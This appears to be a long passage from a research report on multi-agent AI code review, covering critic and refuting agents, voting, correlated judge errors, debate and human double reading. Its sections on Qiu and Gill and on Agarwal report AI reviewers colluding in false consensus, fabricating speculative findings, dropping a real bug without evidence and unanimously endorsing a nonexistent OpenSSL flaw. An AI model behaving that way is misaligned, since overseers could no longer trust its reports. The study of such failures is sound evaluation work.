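An agent that only refutes findings can't find more errors, because it can only remove findings already reported. Suppose a reviewer reports four real bugs and six false alarms, and the refuting agent removes one real bug and four false alarms. Precision rises from 40% to 60%, but the review loses a quarter of the real bugs. The team could make up for this loss by letting the first reviewer report anything suspicious, but only if the refuting agent removes false findings more often than real ones.

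Cai and colleagues' study of misleading explanations offers a small check on whether stricter wording improves discriminability. Telling judges to accept answers conservatively raised both their detection rate and their false-rejection rate. The average rates give a d′ of 0.52 without the instruction and 0.55 with it, while c fell from 0.95 to 0.79, so the judges became stricter but hardly better at telling right answers from wrong ones. However, they saw a persuasive explanation in both conditions, and the instruction was to be cautious, not to attack the answers.

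### Devil's advocates and real dissenters

A devil's advocate is someone assigned to argue against a proposal. The Catholic Church introduced the practice in 1587 to argue against candidates for sainthood, and business schools have taught it as a way to improve decisions. Schwenk's 1990 meta-analysis found that people who heard a devil's advocate made better judgments than people who didn't, according to De Dreu and Weingart (2003).

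The psychologist Charlan Nemeth asked whether an assigned critic works as well as a person who really disagrees. She describes two experiments in Spirituality & Health's *How to Make the Best Decisions* (2018). In the first, groups of four discussed by computer how much compensation to award in an injury case. Participants sat behind partitions, and the researchers had written all the messages that seemed to come from the others. In some groups, one supposed member argued for a much higher sum. This member's arguments were the same whether participants took them for a real opinion or knew that the experimenter had asked the member to play devil's advocate.

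Afterwards, participants listed their thoughts about the case. Those who had faced apparently real dissent had more thoughts of their own and considered both sides, while those who had faced a devil's advocate listed more thoughts supporting the position they already held.

The second experiment, published in 2001, measured solutions to a management problem. It used three kinds of devil's advocate: one the participants knew believed the assigned position, one they knew opposed it, and one whose belief they didn't know. The advocate's own belief made no difference on any measure. Only participants who faced a real dissenter came up with more solutions, and those solutions were also more creative.

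*Productive conflict in group decision making* (Schulz-Hardt, Jochims and Frey, 2002) reports a similar result with 201 employees and managers in groups of three. Groups often look mainly for information that supports the option they already prefer. Real differences of opinion reduced this bias more than a devil's advocate did.

Roberto (2012) reports a more favourable result from a study with Brian Waddell and Sukki Yoon, *Uncovering hidden profiles*. Teams had to solve a murder mystery in which each member held a clue that the others lacked. In some teams, one member had to play devil's advocate, questioning assumptions and probing the others' thinking. These teams did much better than those without a devil's advocate.

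The findings conflict less than they appear to because the studies made different comparisons. Schwenk and Roberto compared having a devil's advocate with having none, while Nemeth and Schulz-Hardt and colleagues compared a devil's advocate with real disagreement. An assigned critic can be better than no critic but worse than someone who really disagrees, although Nemeth's first experiment suggests that the role can also harden a group's opinion.

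The implications for reviewer agents are less clear, because none of these experiments counted errors in a piece of work. Nemeth measured how dissent affected the listeners, and her scripted dissenter had no errors to find. In the murder mystery, it helps to get others to share what they know, but two agents that have read the same files have no private clues to share.

The comparison with real dissent may be the most useful part. A model prompted to object is always playing a role. But if a reviewer works out the expected answer before it sees the function, and the function doesn't match that answer, it objects because of the mismatch rather than its instructions.

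### Reading from a viewpoint

Software inspectors have tried a less combative instruction called perspective-based reading. Each reader checks a document from the viewpoint of someone who will use it, such as a tester, a designer or a user, and gets a procedure to follow. A reader in the tester's role writes a test for each requirement and answers questions about it, including whether a programmer could interpret it differently. To test the rule "refunds within 30 days", the reader has to choose dates, and is then likely to notice that the rule doesn't say when the 30 days start.

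Basili, Green and colleagues tested the method on developers who wrote software for NASA in *The Empirical Investigation of Perspective-Based Reading*. Twelve developers took part in a 1994 pilot and another 14 in 1995. The developers first used their usual method to look for planted defects in requirements documents. Two days later, they learned one of the three perspectives and read different documents. The general documents described a cash machine and a parking garage, and the NASA documents described flight software.

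The researchers then simulated teams of three by combining the defects individual readers had found. The table shows the average share of planted defects these teams found. The p-values come from a test that shuffled readers between the groups.

| Documents | Usual method | Three perspectives | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| General, 1994 | 44.3% | 52.9% | 0.066 |
| NASA, 1994 | 30.1% | 31.3% | 0.43 |
| General, 1995 | 48.2% | 62.4% | 0.0007 |
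| NASA, 1995 | 79.3% | 85.3% | 0.039 |

Everyone used the usual method first, so some of the improvement may come from practice. Basili and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate the effect of practice from the effect of the second method. The scores also measure only the planted defects the teams found, not the false alarms they raised.

The results only weakly support the idea behind the method, that different perspectives find different defects. On the general documents in 1995, individual readers found 24.6% of the defects with their usual method and 32.1% with a perspective. If three such readers missed defects independently, together they would find about 57% and 69%, respectively. The simulated teams found 9 and 6 points less than this. The overlap between readers may have shrunk a little, but most of the teams' gain seems to come from each reader finding more defects.

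In *Are the Perspectives Really Different?*, Regnell, Runeson and Thelin (2000) divided 30 students among the three perspectives and gave them the same two general documents. The groups didn't differ significantly in how many defects they found or in which ones. A simulation indicated that 30 readers were enough to detect fairly small differences.

Regnell and colleagues also reviewed eight earlier experiments that compared reading procedures of this general kind with checklists or unguided reading. Five favoured the procedures, and three did not clearly favour them. Ciolkowski later combined the available experiments on perspective-based reading in *What do we know about perspective-based reading?* (2009). On requirements documents, teams that used perspectives found more errors than teams without guidance but fewer than teams with checklists. Ciolkowski also found strong signs of researcher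 bias in these studies.

A concrete reading task therefore seems to help people more than a variety of viewpoints does, which is a reason to doubt prompts that only assign a persona. "You are a meticulous tester" leaves out the test writing and the questions, which were probably the useful part.

The blogger clementzach tried personas in August 2026 on about 400 short Python problems. Two small models, GPT-5.6 Luna and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, reviewed their own and each other's programs. One system prompt described a cautious, thorough programmer, and the other a creative one with less regard for conventions. The odds of detecting a real bug were 19% higher with the creative persona (p = 0.019), which would raise a detection rate of 30% to about 34%. The persona made no measurable difference to the number of programs still wrong after repair (p = 0.77).

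This is weak evidence. The post gives an overall detection rate of 12.1%, but the regression behind the persona result implies about 30%. The regressions also cover only detection and final errors, so the creative persona may have detected more errors just by flagging more programs, including correct ones. Neither persona had instructions to attack the code.

### A critic for the reviewer

*Adversarial Review* (Qiu and Gill, 2026) sets up the disagreement between two checking agents. A main agent writes a program, a reviewer agent lists its faults, and a critic agent checks the review. The program stays unchanged while the reviewer and the critic exchange messages for up to five rounds. The main agent then edits it, and a new review begins. The process ends when the critic immediately agrees with a review that found no faults.

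The prompts are less hostile than the name suggests. The reviewer is told to look for bugs, edge cases and logic errors. The critic has to decide whether each reported bug is real and whether the reviewer missed any, so it can add findings as well as reject them, unlike an agent that only refutes.

Qiu and Gill tested the method on 105 competitive programming problems from LiveCodeBench, using Claude Sonnet 4.5 in every role. They compared it with simpler methods and with MARS, an existing system in which three reviewers work separately and a fourth agent weighs their reviews.

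| Method | Agents | Tasks solved | Hard tasks solved, out of 57 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No review | 1 | 77% | 35 |
| Self-refinement | 1 | 77% | 35 |
| One reviewer | 2 | 77% | 36 |
| Two reviewers | 3 | 75% | 34 |
| MARS | 5 | 82% | 39 |
| Reviewer and critic | 3 | 87% | 43 |

Elsewhere in the paper, Qiu and Gill report 85% and 43 hard tasks for MARS, but the gains they describe match the table, where both figures are lower.

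With 105 tasks, the difference between 77% and 87% is ten tasks. The strength of this evidence depends on how many tasks each method solved that the other didn't. If the reviewer and critic solved everything the single reviewer did plus ten more, chance would rarely explain the difference (p = 0.002). If they solved 20 new tasks but lost ten others, chance could easily explain it (p = 0.10). The reviewer and critic beat MARS by only about five tasks.

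The gain may also have come from extra rounds of editing rather than from the critic. The main agent edited its program once in the setups with one or two reviewers, but with the critic it could edit, get a new review and edit again. A single reviewer with the same number of rounds would have been a fairer comparison. The final success rate also combines detection, false alarms and the quality of the repairs, so it can't show whether the critic improved discriminability.

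A larger test used the 500 real software issues in SWE-bench Verified. The agent with a reviewer and critic resolved 75.2%, compared with 72.6% for MARS and 71.6% for an agent without review. It used about 4.5 times as many tokens as the agent without review.

Two of these issues show how the critic could help or harm. In matplotlib, a Python library for charts, resetting an axis erased some of its settings. The reviewer at first accepted a patch that treated the symptom, but the critic objected, and the main agent repaired the code that erased the settings. In astropy, a library for astronomy, the reviewer asked what would happen if a user called a certain function separately. The critic did not object to the question, though it was unrelated to the issue. The main agent made extra changes in response, and its patch failed the tests. The agent without review had solved the same issue with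 a smaller patch.

### When the reviewer and critic agree too easily

Qiu and Gill also tested how well the agents review other people's code. The agents commented on 100 real pull requests, and GPT-5.2 matched their comments with those of the human reviewers. The reviewer and critic pair had the lowest F1, at 0.457. A single reviewer scored 0.495, MARS 0.501 and two separate reviewers 0.503.

Qiu and Gill blame false consensus, in which the two agents agreed without enough evidence. In one pull request, the reviewer reported a real bug along with several hesitant concerns. The critic endorsed them all and added another speculative one, and the judge classed three of the five comments as fabricated. In another, the reviewer approved the code and the critic raised a real bug. The reviewer replied confidently but cited no code, the critic conceded, and the final review left out the bug.

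The revised prompts require the critic to cite contradicting code if it disagrees with a finding. The critic can also agree, or raise a concern without citing such code. If it raises a concern, the reviewer must either cite code that confirms the bug and keep the finding, or cite code that refutes it and drop the finding. With these prompts, F1 rose to 0.533, the highest score in the comparison.

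A good argument for this change is that evidence from the code could help in both cases. The first produced too many findings and the second too few, so making the agents stricter or more lenient overall would have fixed one problem and worsened the other.

The reported gain is harder to trust. Qiu and Gill revised the prompts after seeing these failures and scored them on the same 100 pull requests. They didn't revise the other methods' prompts, though that might have improved those methods too. The 0.03 lead over two separate reviewers could disappear on new pull requests. They claim that structured disagreement reliably fixes false consensus and improves results on three benchmarks, but they tested the revised prompts on only one.

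F1 also can't distinguish better judgment from a different threshold for reporting bugs. If the original reviews had a precision of 40% and a recall of 53.3%, their F1 would be about 0.457. Raising either precision to 53.3% or recall to 80%, with the other unchanged, would increase it to about 0.533. The revised instructions tell the reviewer to keep all its findings when the critic agrees, and not to drop one merely because the critic calls it speculative. This could raise recall by making the reviewer more willing to report doubtful bugs. The scoring can also count a real bug as a false alarm if the human reviewers didn't mention it.

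### Agents with orders to refute

*Refute-or-Promote* (Agarwal, 2026) used much more aggressive instructions. Over 31 days, agents looked for defects in seven targets, including security libraries and compilers. For each suspected vulnerability, one agent argued that it was real and two tried to disprove it. All three worked in fresh sessions, and the two opposing agents saw only the claim, so the first agent's argument couldn't influence them. Findings that survived went through a second round with more agents, then a practical test, then a check by a model from another family.

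The process rejected about 135 of 171 suspected vulnerabilities, or 79%. In two campaigns that used the final version of the procedure, it rejected 25 of 30. These rates are weak evidence that the agents could tell real vulnerabilities from false ones, because rejecting four out of five findings at random would produce similar rates. Software maintainers accepted some of the surviving findings, which suggests that the selection was much better than random. But Agarwal didn't measure how many real vulnerabilities were among the rejected findings, or remove any stage to test its contribution. The procedure also changed during the campaign, and one person ran all of it.

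The attackers lowered the severity rating of a vulnerability in eight of nine cases. Agarwal treats these changes as corrections of exaggerated ratings. They may well be, but agents told to argue against a finding would tend to lower its rating even if it were accurate.

Before Agarwal made the practical test mandatory, more than 80 agents worked on OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, and endorsed a serious flaw that didn't exist. Agarwal writes in some places that all the agents endorsed it, and in others that ten dedicated reviewers did so unanimously. Some of the agents were told to attack the finding, but they all made the same wrong assumption about how OpenSSL handles certain invalid messages. An agent in a fresh session then compiled the library and ran a short test. The flaw could exist only if OpenSSL responded differently to two kinds of invalid input, but the responses were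 identical.

Telling a reviewer to refute a finding doesn't help if the reviewer shares the assumption behind it. In another library, three agents misread a specification in the same way, and an agent with adversarial instructions caught the mistake. But that agent also had a fresh context and ran on a more capable model, so the instructions may not be why it caught the mistake.

The agents also unanimously rejected a real vulnerability in lcms2, a colour management library, arguing that an attacker would need an impractically large file of 174 MB. Another agent, assigned to look for other ways to trigger the flaw, found one that needed only 4.8 KB. Agarwal notes that the process has no automatic way to recover such findings and relies on a person to overrule the agents. A team that uses refuting agents should therefore keep rejected findings and the reasons for rejecting them, and test any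 reason that rests on an unchecked assumption, such as the file size needed for this attack.

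## How much do additional reviewers and voting add?

Dozens of agents endorsed the OpenSSL flaw that didn't exist, so having many reviewers is no protection by itself. The benefit of extra reviewers depends on how a team combines their verdicts and how often the reviewers are wrong on the same cases.

### Four ways to combine reviews

Suppose three reviewer agents check each change to the shop's software. With pooling, the team rejects a change if any reviewer rejects it. With a majority vote, at least two must reject it, and with unanimity, all three must. The team can also pass the pooled rejections to a final arbiter, an agent or a person who decides which ones to uphold.

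In the table, each reviewer catches 50% of wrong artifacts and rejects 10% of correct ones, and the reviewers err independently. The arbiter upholds 90% of justified rejections and 30% of unjustified ones, which assumes it is a better judge than the reviewers.

| Rule | Wrong artifacts rejected | Correct artifacts rejected | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| One reviewer | 50% | 10% | 1.28 |
| Pooling | 87.5% | 27.1% | 1.76 |
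| Majority vote | 50% | 2.8% | 1.91 |
| Unanimity | 12.5% | 0.1% | 1.94 |
| Pooling with an arbiter | 78.8% | 8.1% | 2.19 |

A wrong artifact gets past the pool only if all three reviewers miss it, which happens 0.5³ or 12.5% of the time. A correct one gets through only if all three accept it, which happens 0.9³ or 72.9% of the time. A majority vote rejects a wrong artifact if at least two reviewers reject it, which happens 3 × 0.5² × 0.5 + 0.5³ or 50% of the time. It rejects a correct artifact 3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ or 2.8% of the time.

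Pooling, majority and unanimity all have a higher d′ than a single reviewer because three independent opinions carry more information than one. The choice among these rules mostly sets the acceptance threshold.

The majority vote in the table catches no more errors than a single reviewer. Voting filters out false alarms, but it raises detection only when each reviewer catches more than half of the errors. If each reviewer caught 40% of errors, a majority would catch 35.2%, and if each caught 60%, it would catch 64.8%.

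Many reviewers don't meet that condition on real work. Claude Opus 5.5, the best judge in Cuadron and Gupta's experiment, rejected 23% of wrong implementations and 7.8% of correct ones. Three independent reviewers with those rates would catch about 13% of wrong implementations by majority vote. Pooling would catch 54% but also reject 22% of correct work.

These rules combine verdicts, but combining individual findings raises another problem. Two reviewers may reject the refund function for unrelated reasons, so a majority rejects it even though no two reviewers reported the same fault. If the team requires two reviewers to report the same fault, it loses every fault that only one reviewer noticed, which in Stone's case study would have been 87 of the 154 confirmed defects. *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems* (2026) similarly found that reviewers running on different models flagged partly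 different paragraphs of research papers. These differences favour pooling all the findings, provided that a later step removes the false ones.

An arbiter can do this if it has better evidence than the reviewers had, such as the result of running a refund request through the function.

### Condorcet's theorem and hard defects

The mathematician Condorcet published the theorem behind majority voting in 1785. If voters err independently and each is right with the same probability above one half, a majority vote is right more often than a single voter, and its accuracy approaches certainty as voters are added. When each voter is right 60% of the time, a majority vote among three is right 64.8% of the time, and a vote among nine is right 73.3% of the time. If each voter is right less than half the time, adding voters makes the majority vote less accurate.

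For reviewers, the condition has to hold separately for wrong and for correct artifacts. If one artifact in five is wrong, each reviewer in the table judges 82% of all artifacts correctly. But it catches only half of the wrong ones, so a vote doesn't improve detection.

The independence condition is harder to meet. In the earlier example, reviewers miss 10% of the defects in an easy half and 70% of those in a hard half. Each reviewer catches 60% of defects on average, and the theorem would predict a gain from voting if their errors were independent, but a majority vote of three catches only 59.4%. The vote raises detection of easy defects from 90% to 97.2% and lowers detection of hard ones from 30% to 21.6%. Pooling all three reviewers' findings still helps, catching 82.8% of defects, though this is less than the 93.6% predicted by multiplying their average miss rates.

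In the same example, the return on pooling falls quickly. The first reviewer catches 60% of defects, the second adds 15 percentage points and the third adds 7.8. Suppose, as before, that 20 of the shop's 100 changes are wrong, a missed error costs $2,000 and a review costs $20. The third reviewer then catches about 1.6 more errors, worth $3,120, for $2,000 in reviews. If it also rejects 10% of correct changes, independently of the others, it rejects about 6.5 correct changes that the first two accepted. The third reviewer is therefore worth paying for only if each of those false rejections costs less than about $170.

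The one-half condition applies to accept-or-reject verdicts. When reviewers work out an answer themselves, the right answer only has to be more common than any single wrong one. *Debate or Vote* (Choi, Zhu and Li, 2025) proves this for a large enough group of independent voters. Suppose 40% of reviewers correctly count the refund period from delivery. A large group will choose delivery if the other 60% split evenly over three wrong readings, but it will choose the order date if they all count from that date.

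### The effective number of reviewers

A formula from survey sampling, which Leslie Kish described in 1965, converts correlation into an effective number of reviewers. The average of k independent opinions with variance σ² has variance σ²/k. If every pair of opinions has correlation φ, the variance of the average rises to σ²(1 + (k − 1)φ)/k. The effective number is the number of independent opinions whose average would be equally variable:

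effective number = k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

For nine judges with an average correlation (φ) of 0.391, the effective number of judges is 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391), or 2.18. Adding more judges with the same correlation can never raise it above 1/φ, which is 2.56 here. For two reviewers with a φ of 0.31, roughly the correlation between Claude's and GPT-5.4's misses in Song's experiment, the effective number is 1.5.

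The formula describes how much an average of opinions varies, so it doesn't predict how many defects a pool of reviewers would miss. It also doesn't account for ability, so two poor reviewers with unrelated errors count as two even if one good reviewer would catch more defects than both.

### Nine judges from seven families

The correlation of 0.391 comes from *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026). Nine models from seven families, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, answered 1,000 questions from each of three language-inference datasets. In two of these, MNLI and SNLI, a model reads two sentences and decides whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. In AlphaNLI, it chooses between two hypotheses. One hundred people had answered each question, and their most common answer counted as correct. Kohli also used RewardBench, in which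 a judge picks the better of two replies.

To estimate what independent judges would have achieved, Kohli recorded how often each judge made each kind of mistake at three levels of difficulty, then simulated votes in which the judges erred independently at those rates.

| Dataset | Effective number of judges | Majority of nine | Best single judge | Independent prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 2.18 | 72.0% | 71.8% | 94.0% |
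| SNLI | 2.35 | 77.7% | 84.2% | 91.7% |
| AlphaNLI | 2.48 | 88.7% | 91.2% | 96.3% |
| RewardBench | 1.99 | 92.7% | 95.5% | 99.5% |

On the three inference datasets, the panel's accuracy was 8 to 22 percentage points below the accuracy predicted for independent judges. The best single judge matched the panel on MNLI and beat it on the other two. All nine judges were wrong on 51 MNLI questions, but if their errors were independent, the expected number would be less than one.

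Agreement was also weaker evidence than it looked. When all nine judges gave the same answer on MNLI, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with about 0.02% if they had been independent. A team that releases code whenever its whole panel approves could similarly overestimate the code's safety.

Using judges from different model families added little independence here. The average correlation on MNLI was only 0.047 higher for pairs from the same family than for pairs from different families. The three most correlated pairs were all from different families, including Claude and Gemini at 0.60. Rewording the prompt or adding randomness hardly changed the effective number, and asking the judges to reason step by step lowered it to 1.94.

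More complex ways of counting the votes didn't help much. Kohli tried weighting judges by their accuracy, and also tried Dawid–Skene, which infers each judge's reliability from the pattern of agreement. Neither closed more than 11% of the gap between the panel's actual performance and the performance predicted for independent judges on any dataset. A third method, which used the correlations between judges, closed about 21% on RewardBench but did worse than a plain vote on AlphaNLI.

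Comparing the panel with the best judge is somewhat unfair to the panel, because identifying that judge required the correct answers. The best judge was Qwen3-32B on MNLI and Claude Sonnet 4.5 on SNLI. A team that chose Claude for its SNLI result would have scored 68.3% on MNLI, below the panel's 72.0%. The average judge scored 67.5% on MNLI, so voting was a reasonable choice for a team that couldn't tell which judge was best.

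Kohli attributes only 6.8% of the MNLI gap to shared difficulty, or 13.5% with ten difficulty levels instead of three. But these levels reflect how much people disagreed, and questions can be hard for models without being hard for people. The figures therefore don't rule out the kind of shared difficulty in Eckhardt and Lee's model. The datasets also contain many ambiguous questions, where the most common human answer may not be the only defensible one. On the 179 MNLI questions where at least 80% of people agreed, the effective number was a little higher, at 2.67.

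Kohli warns that correlations may differ in code review. A reviewer that can run a test has a source of evidence that none of these judges had.

### A panel that beat its best member

Panels of language-model judges became popular after Verga, Hofstätter and colleagues proposed them in *Replacing Judges with Juries* (2024). They combined the scores of several smaller models and reported that such a panel could match or outperform one large judge. Kohli points out that they compared the panel with the average judge, so their result doesn't rule out a single judge that beats the panel.

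*SynthAVE* (Scarinci, Negri and colleagues, 2026) reports a panel of judges that outperformed each of its members. To check product descriptions for an online catalogue, a judge read the text for a product, such as a laptop stand with a "silver finish", and decided whether a claimed value like "color: silver" was correct, incorrect or impossible to determine. Seven models from different families each used three prompts, and all 21 configurations judged 12,726 products.

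The average correlation between two configurations' errors was 0.53 if they used the same model and 0.34 if they used different ones. The overall average was 0.36, so the panel had about 2.6 effective votes. Yet its majority was right 95.2% of the time, compared with 92.1% for the best single configuration.

The study also shows how well a team does with a given number of reviews. A single configuration averaged 88.0%. Using three prompts with one model raised this to 89.9%, while using three models with one prompt each raised it to 91.8%. All seven models with one prompt each reached 93.2%. Changing the model therefore helped more than changing the prompt, as expected from the correlations.

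However, the reference labels favour the panel. The program that generated each product description also gave it a label, and Scarinci and colleagues accepted that label without human review if the panel's majority agreed with it. This happened for 88.9% of products. The panel is therefore always scored as correct on those products, and a judge that disagrees with it is scored as wrong.

An expert who checked 400 of the accepted labels overturned 12. Scarinci and colleagues estimate from this that about 2.1% of all final labels are wrong. Correcting those labels would lower the panel's accuracy to about 93%. The best configuration could gain or lose up to two points, depending on how often it dissented correctly. The panel's 3-point lead could therefore be real, or the panel could actually trail by 1 point.

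Even so, the panel probably improved accuracy more here than in Kohli's experiment. The vote removed about 60% of the average judge's errors, compared with 14% on MNLI, despite similar effective numbers. Some of this difference comes from the labels, but the tasks differ too. Product text usually makes the answer clear, so most judges are right about most products and the majority can outvote the few that are wrong. Unanimous votes were also more trustworthy, and the expert found no mistakes in 100 of them. A team can't tell from the effective number alone whether its panel will beat its best reviewer.

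### When one reviewer fails badly

When reviewers return a severity or quality score instead of a verdict, averaging the scores can hide what most of them found. Suppose three reviewers rate the severity of the refund error from 0 to 10. Two give it an 8, while the third returns malformed output that the script records as 0. The average is 5.3, but the median is 8.

*ROPOLL* (Acharya, Pan and Verkhovsky, 2026) studies this problem for judges that score several qualities at once. It replaces the average with the geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance to all the judges' score vectors. When each judge gives only one score, this is the ordinary median. As long as fewer than half the judges fail, their bad scores can move the result only a limited distance, however extreme they are.

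Such failures are common enough to matter. The script couldn't read 0.6% of judges' outputs on one benchmark and 3.4% on another, where the rate for one small Gemma model was 33%. To test more severe cases, the researchers replaced some scores with random extreme values. With 30% of scores replaced, the geometric median of three judges had a typical error of 1.18 points on a scale from 0 to 4, compared with about 1.45 for the average. With no scores replaced, using the geometric median instead of the average increased the error by at most 6.4%, and usually by around 1%.

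Under the same conditions, a single judge with 675 billion parameters had an error of 1.55, higher than that of three judges totalling 38 billion. But when 30% of a single judge's scores are replaced, there are no other judges' scores to offset them, so this comparison makes small panels look better than they would against a reliable large judge.

The error fell sharply between one and three judges and levelled off after that. Acharya and colleagues estimate from the correlations that three judges were equivalent to only 1.45 to 1.58 independent ones. Their method protects against one judge failing alone, but not against a mistake that most judges share. Tanveer's experiment counted unreadable accept-or-reject reviews as acceptances, which would favour the author in a vote. Rerunning failed reviews or leaving them out of the count would avoid this bias.

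### Combining models or repeating one

Most of these studies asked judges to classify sentences or score text. *RTLReviewBench* (Mahmud, 2026) tested voting on a different task, finding defects in hardware designs. The benchmark has 114 pairs of modules in Verilog, a language for describing circuits. The modules in each pair share a specification, but one passes its tests in a simulator and the other fails. Most of the faulty modules contain real mistakes made by language models. Twelve models each read one module at a time with its specification and, without running the module, judged whether it was correct.

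Eleven of the twelve reviewers missed at most 3.5% of the faulty modules, but their false-rejection rates ranged from 2% to 59%. Voting should help such reviewers by filtering out false alarms, unless they reject most correct work. GPT-4.1 rejected 58.8% of correct modules, and a majority of three independent reviewers like it would reject 63%.

The best single model, Claude Haiku 5.5, judged 97.4% of modules correctly. Mahmud used one part of the data to choose three models from different providers and tested their majority vote on the rest, where it also scored 97.4%. The best trio chosen in hindsight reached 98.2%, or two more correct modules out of 228.

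Running one model repeatedly did no better. Mahmud ran three models five times each, with some randomness, and took the majority verdict. The table compares this with one ordinary run and with one run in which the model had to trace the design's behaviour before giving its verdict.

| Model | One run | Majority of five | One run, reasoning first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 97.4% | 96.1% | 97.4% |
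| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 93.4% | 93.4% | 93.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | 83.8% | 83.3% | 88.6% |

All five runs gave the same verdict on 93% to 94% of modules, so a vote could correct little. GPT-5.4 was wrong all five times on 28 modules. These errors resemble the self-consistent errors that Tan and colleagues measured, and more runs would only repeat them. For weaker reviewers, asking for the reasoning first seems to be a better use of money than more runs. It raised GPT-4.1's accuracy from 69.7% to 86.0% with a single run.

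Mahmud sensibly recommends combining different models over resampling one, but the evidence for this is weaker than the scores make it appear. The trio that scored 98.2% was 14.9 points ahead of five runs of GPT-5.4, mainly because its members were better reviewers. It was only 2.2 points ahead of five runs of Claude Haiku 5.5, and that difference could be due to chance.

The trade-off in the first table also appears in real verdicts when two reviewers are combined. Claude Haiku 5.5 alone missed four faulty modules and rejected two correct ones. Rejecting a module only when both Haiku and Gemini 3.1 Pro rejected it removed one of the false rejections but left all four misses. Gemini 3.8 Flash alone missed no faulty modules but rejected 15 correct ones, and rejecting a module when either Flash or Haiku rejected it only added a sixteenth false rejection.

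Treating disagreement as a reason to collect other evidence was more useful. Haiku and Gemini 3.1 Pro agreed on 219 of the 228 modules and were right about 217 of those. Mahmud suggests sending the other nine to a simulator. If it settled all nine correctly, two errors would remain, compared with six for Haiku alone. The simulator doesn't share the models' errors about Verilog, though it depends on having good tests. The models agreed on the two modules they both got wrong, so this procedure would never send those to the simulator.

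*When Policies Change Probabilities* (2026), a study of software patches, also found no clear benefit from voting. It tested votes, pooled scores, medians and several kinds of trained combination. The combination that did best on separate calibration data tied with the strongest single reviewer, and both judged the two patches in a pair correctly 73.5% of the time. The highest result for any method was 74.5%, and the confidence interval for that gain included zero.

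### What reviewers lose by reading each other first

Reviewers can also exchange findings before they vote, which could help if one has noticed something the others can check. But this creates a new source of shared error, because a reviewer may accept another's mistake or drop a correct finding that nobody else supports. If discussion raises the correlation between three reviewers from 0.3 to 0.8, the effective number of independent reviewers falls from 1.9 to 1.2, and the vote looks more unanimous than the evidence justifies.

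In multi-agent debate, several models answer a question, read each other's answers and revise their own over one or more rounds. Choi and colleagues separated the effect of debating from that of having several agents. They had five copies of a small model answer questions from seven benchmarks, on subjects including arithmetic, medicine and logic. They then compared three forms of debate with a majority vote on the agents' first answers. The table shows average accuracy.

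| Method | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| One agent | 72.1% | 62.0% |
| Best form of debate | 73.8% | 69.9% |
| Majority vote without debate | 76.9% | 72.4% |

Voting without debate had the highest average accuracy for both models, ahead of all nine combinations of debate form and number of rounds. Accuracy tended to fall as debates got longer. When every Qwen agent could read all the others' responses, average accuracy fell from 73.8% after two rounds to 70.5% after five. The largest loss was in arithmetic, where voting scored 99% and five rounds of this debate scored 67%. Debate beat voting on some benchmarks, including the common-sense test with Qwen. Debate did better with a larger Qwen model, but voting still accounted for most of the gain over a single agent.

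Choi and colleagues explain the result with a simple model of belief. Suppose an agent's belief is like a count of ten earlier observations, six for the right answer and four for a wrong one, so it gives the right answer 60% of the time. It then reads an answer from another agent with the same belief and adds that answer to the count. The answer has a 60% chance of being right, which would raise the belief to 7/11, or 63.6%, and a 40% chance of being wrong, which would lower it to 6/11, or 54.5%. The expected belief is 0.6 × 63.6% + 0.4 × 54.5%, which is still 60%.

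In this model, debate is a martingale, a process whose expected next value equals its current value. Debate moves agents towards or away from the right answer by chance, with no gain on average, whereas a majority vote of three independent agents would already be right 64.8% of the time.

The argument depends on agents giving right and wrong answers the same weight. *Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate* (2026) contrasts it with work by Hu and colleagues (2025), who prove that debate can beat a majority vote under certain conditions. In their model, agents use each other's answers to infer the concept underlying a question. Choi and colleagues also improved debate by giving correct answers more influence than misleading ones.

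Reviewers could do something similar by backing their findings with evidence, as Qiu and Gill's revised prompts required. The agents in the voting experiments answered questions and had no tests to show each other, so the results may understate how much debate can improve a review.

The direct evidence on code review is less encouraging and harder to interpret. *SWR-Bench* (2025) tested review tools on 1,000 pull requests, half of which needed no significant changes. One tool, CR-Agent, has two agents, one for formatting and one for functional defects, that debate before writing a report. Its average F1 was 9.2%, compared with 12.5% for a plain prompt to one model and 18.7% for PR-Review, a single-pass tool with more careful instructions. CR-Agent raised more false alarms than the plain prompt and found fewer of the needed changes (18.1% versus 20.4%). The tools also differed in their prompts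 and roles, so the debate may not be what lowered CR-Agent's score. Merging several independent reviews raised both recall and F1 on the same benchmark.

A team that wants its reviewers to discuss their findings can have each one submit a report before reading the others. The script saves these first reports, then lets the reviewers respond to each other. If one reviewer reports the date error and then withdraws it because two others approved the function, the arbiter can still see the original finding and test it.

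## What have human second-opinion systems shown about independence?

Hospitals and crime laboratories have long had to decide whether a second checker should know what the first one concluded. In breast screening, two people interpret the same X-ray, much as two reviewer agents might read the same code. Studies of this practice cover more than a million double-checked cases, far more than any experiment with agents. A fingerprint verifier or a second nurse checks something that a colleague has already decided or prepared, which is closer to a reviewer agent checking an author's work.

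### Two readers for every mammogram

According to *Service and clinical impacts of reader bias in breast cancer screening*, two trained readers usually examine each mammogram (a breast X-ray) in European screening programmes, while a single reader is the norm in the United States. When two readers disagree about whether to recall a woman for further tests, some programmes recall her anyway, which amounts to pooling. Others use arbitration, in which a third reader or a group discussion settles the case.

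*Double Reading in Breast Cancer Screening* (Taylor-Phillips, Jenkinson and colleagues, 2018) measured what the second reader adds in England, using a year of routine records from 33 centres in the CO-OPS trial, all of which arbitrated disagreements. *Impact of the second reader on screening outcome at blinded double reading* (Coolen, Voogd and colleagues, 2018) did the same for a Dutch region that recalled every woman on whom the readers disagreed. The English figures in the table come from the summary in Radiology Monthly (2019).

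| | England, with arbitration | Dutch region, without arbitration |
|---|---|---|
| Women screened | 805,206 | 99,013 |
| First reader would recall | 4.8% | 3.0% |
| Recalled after both readings | 4.1% | 3.6% |
| Cancers that only the second reader found | 627 of 7,055 (8.9%) | 82 of 698 (11.7%) |
| Second readings per additional cancer | about 1,280 | about 1,210 |

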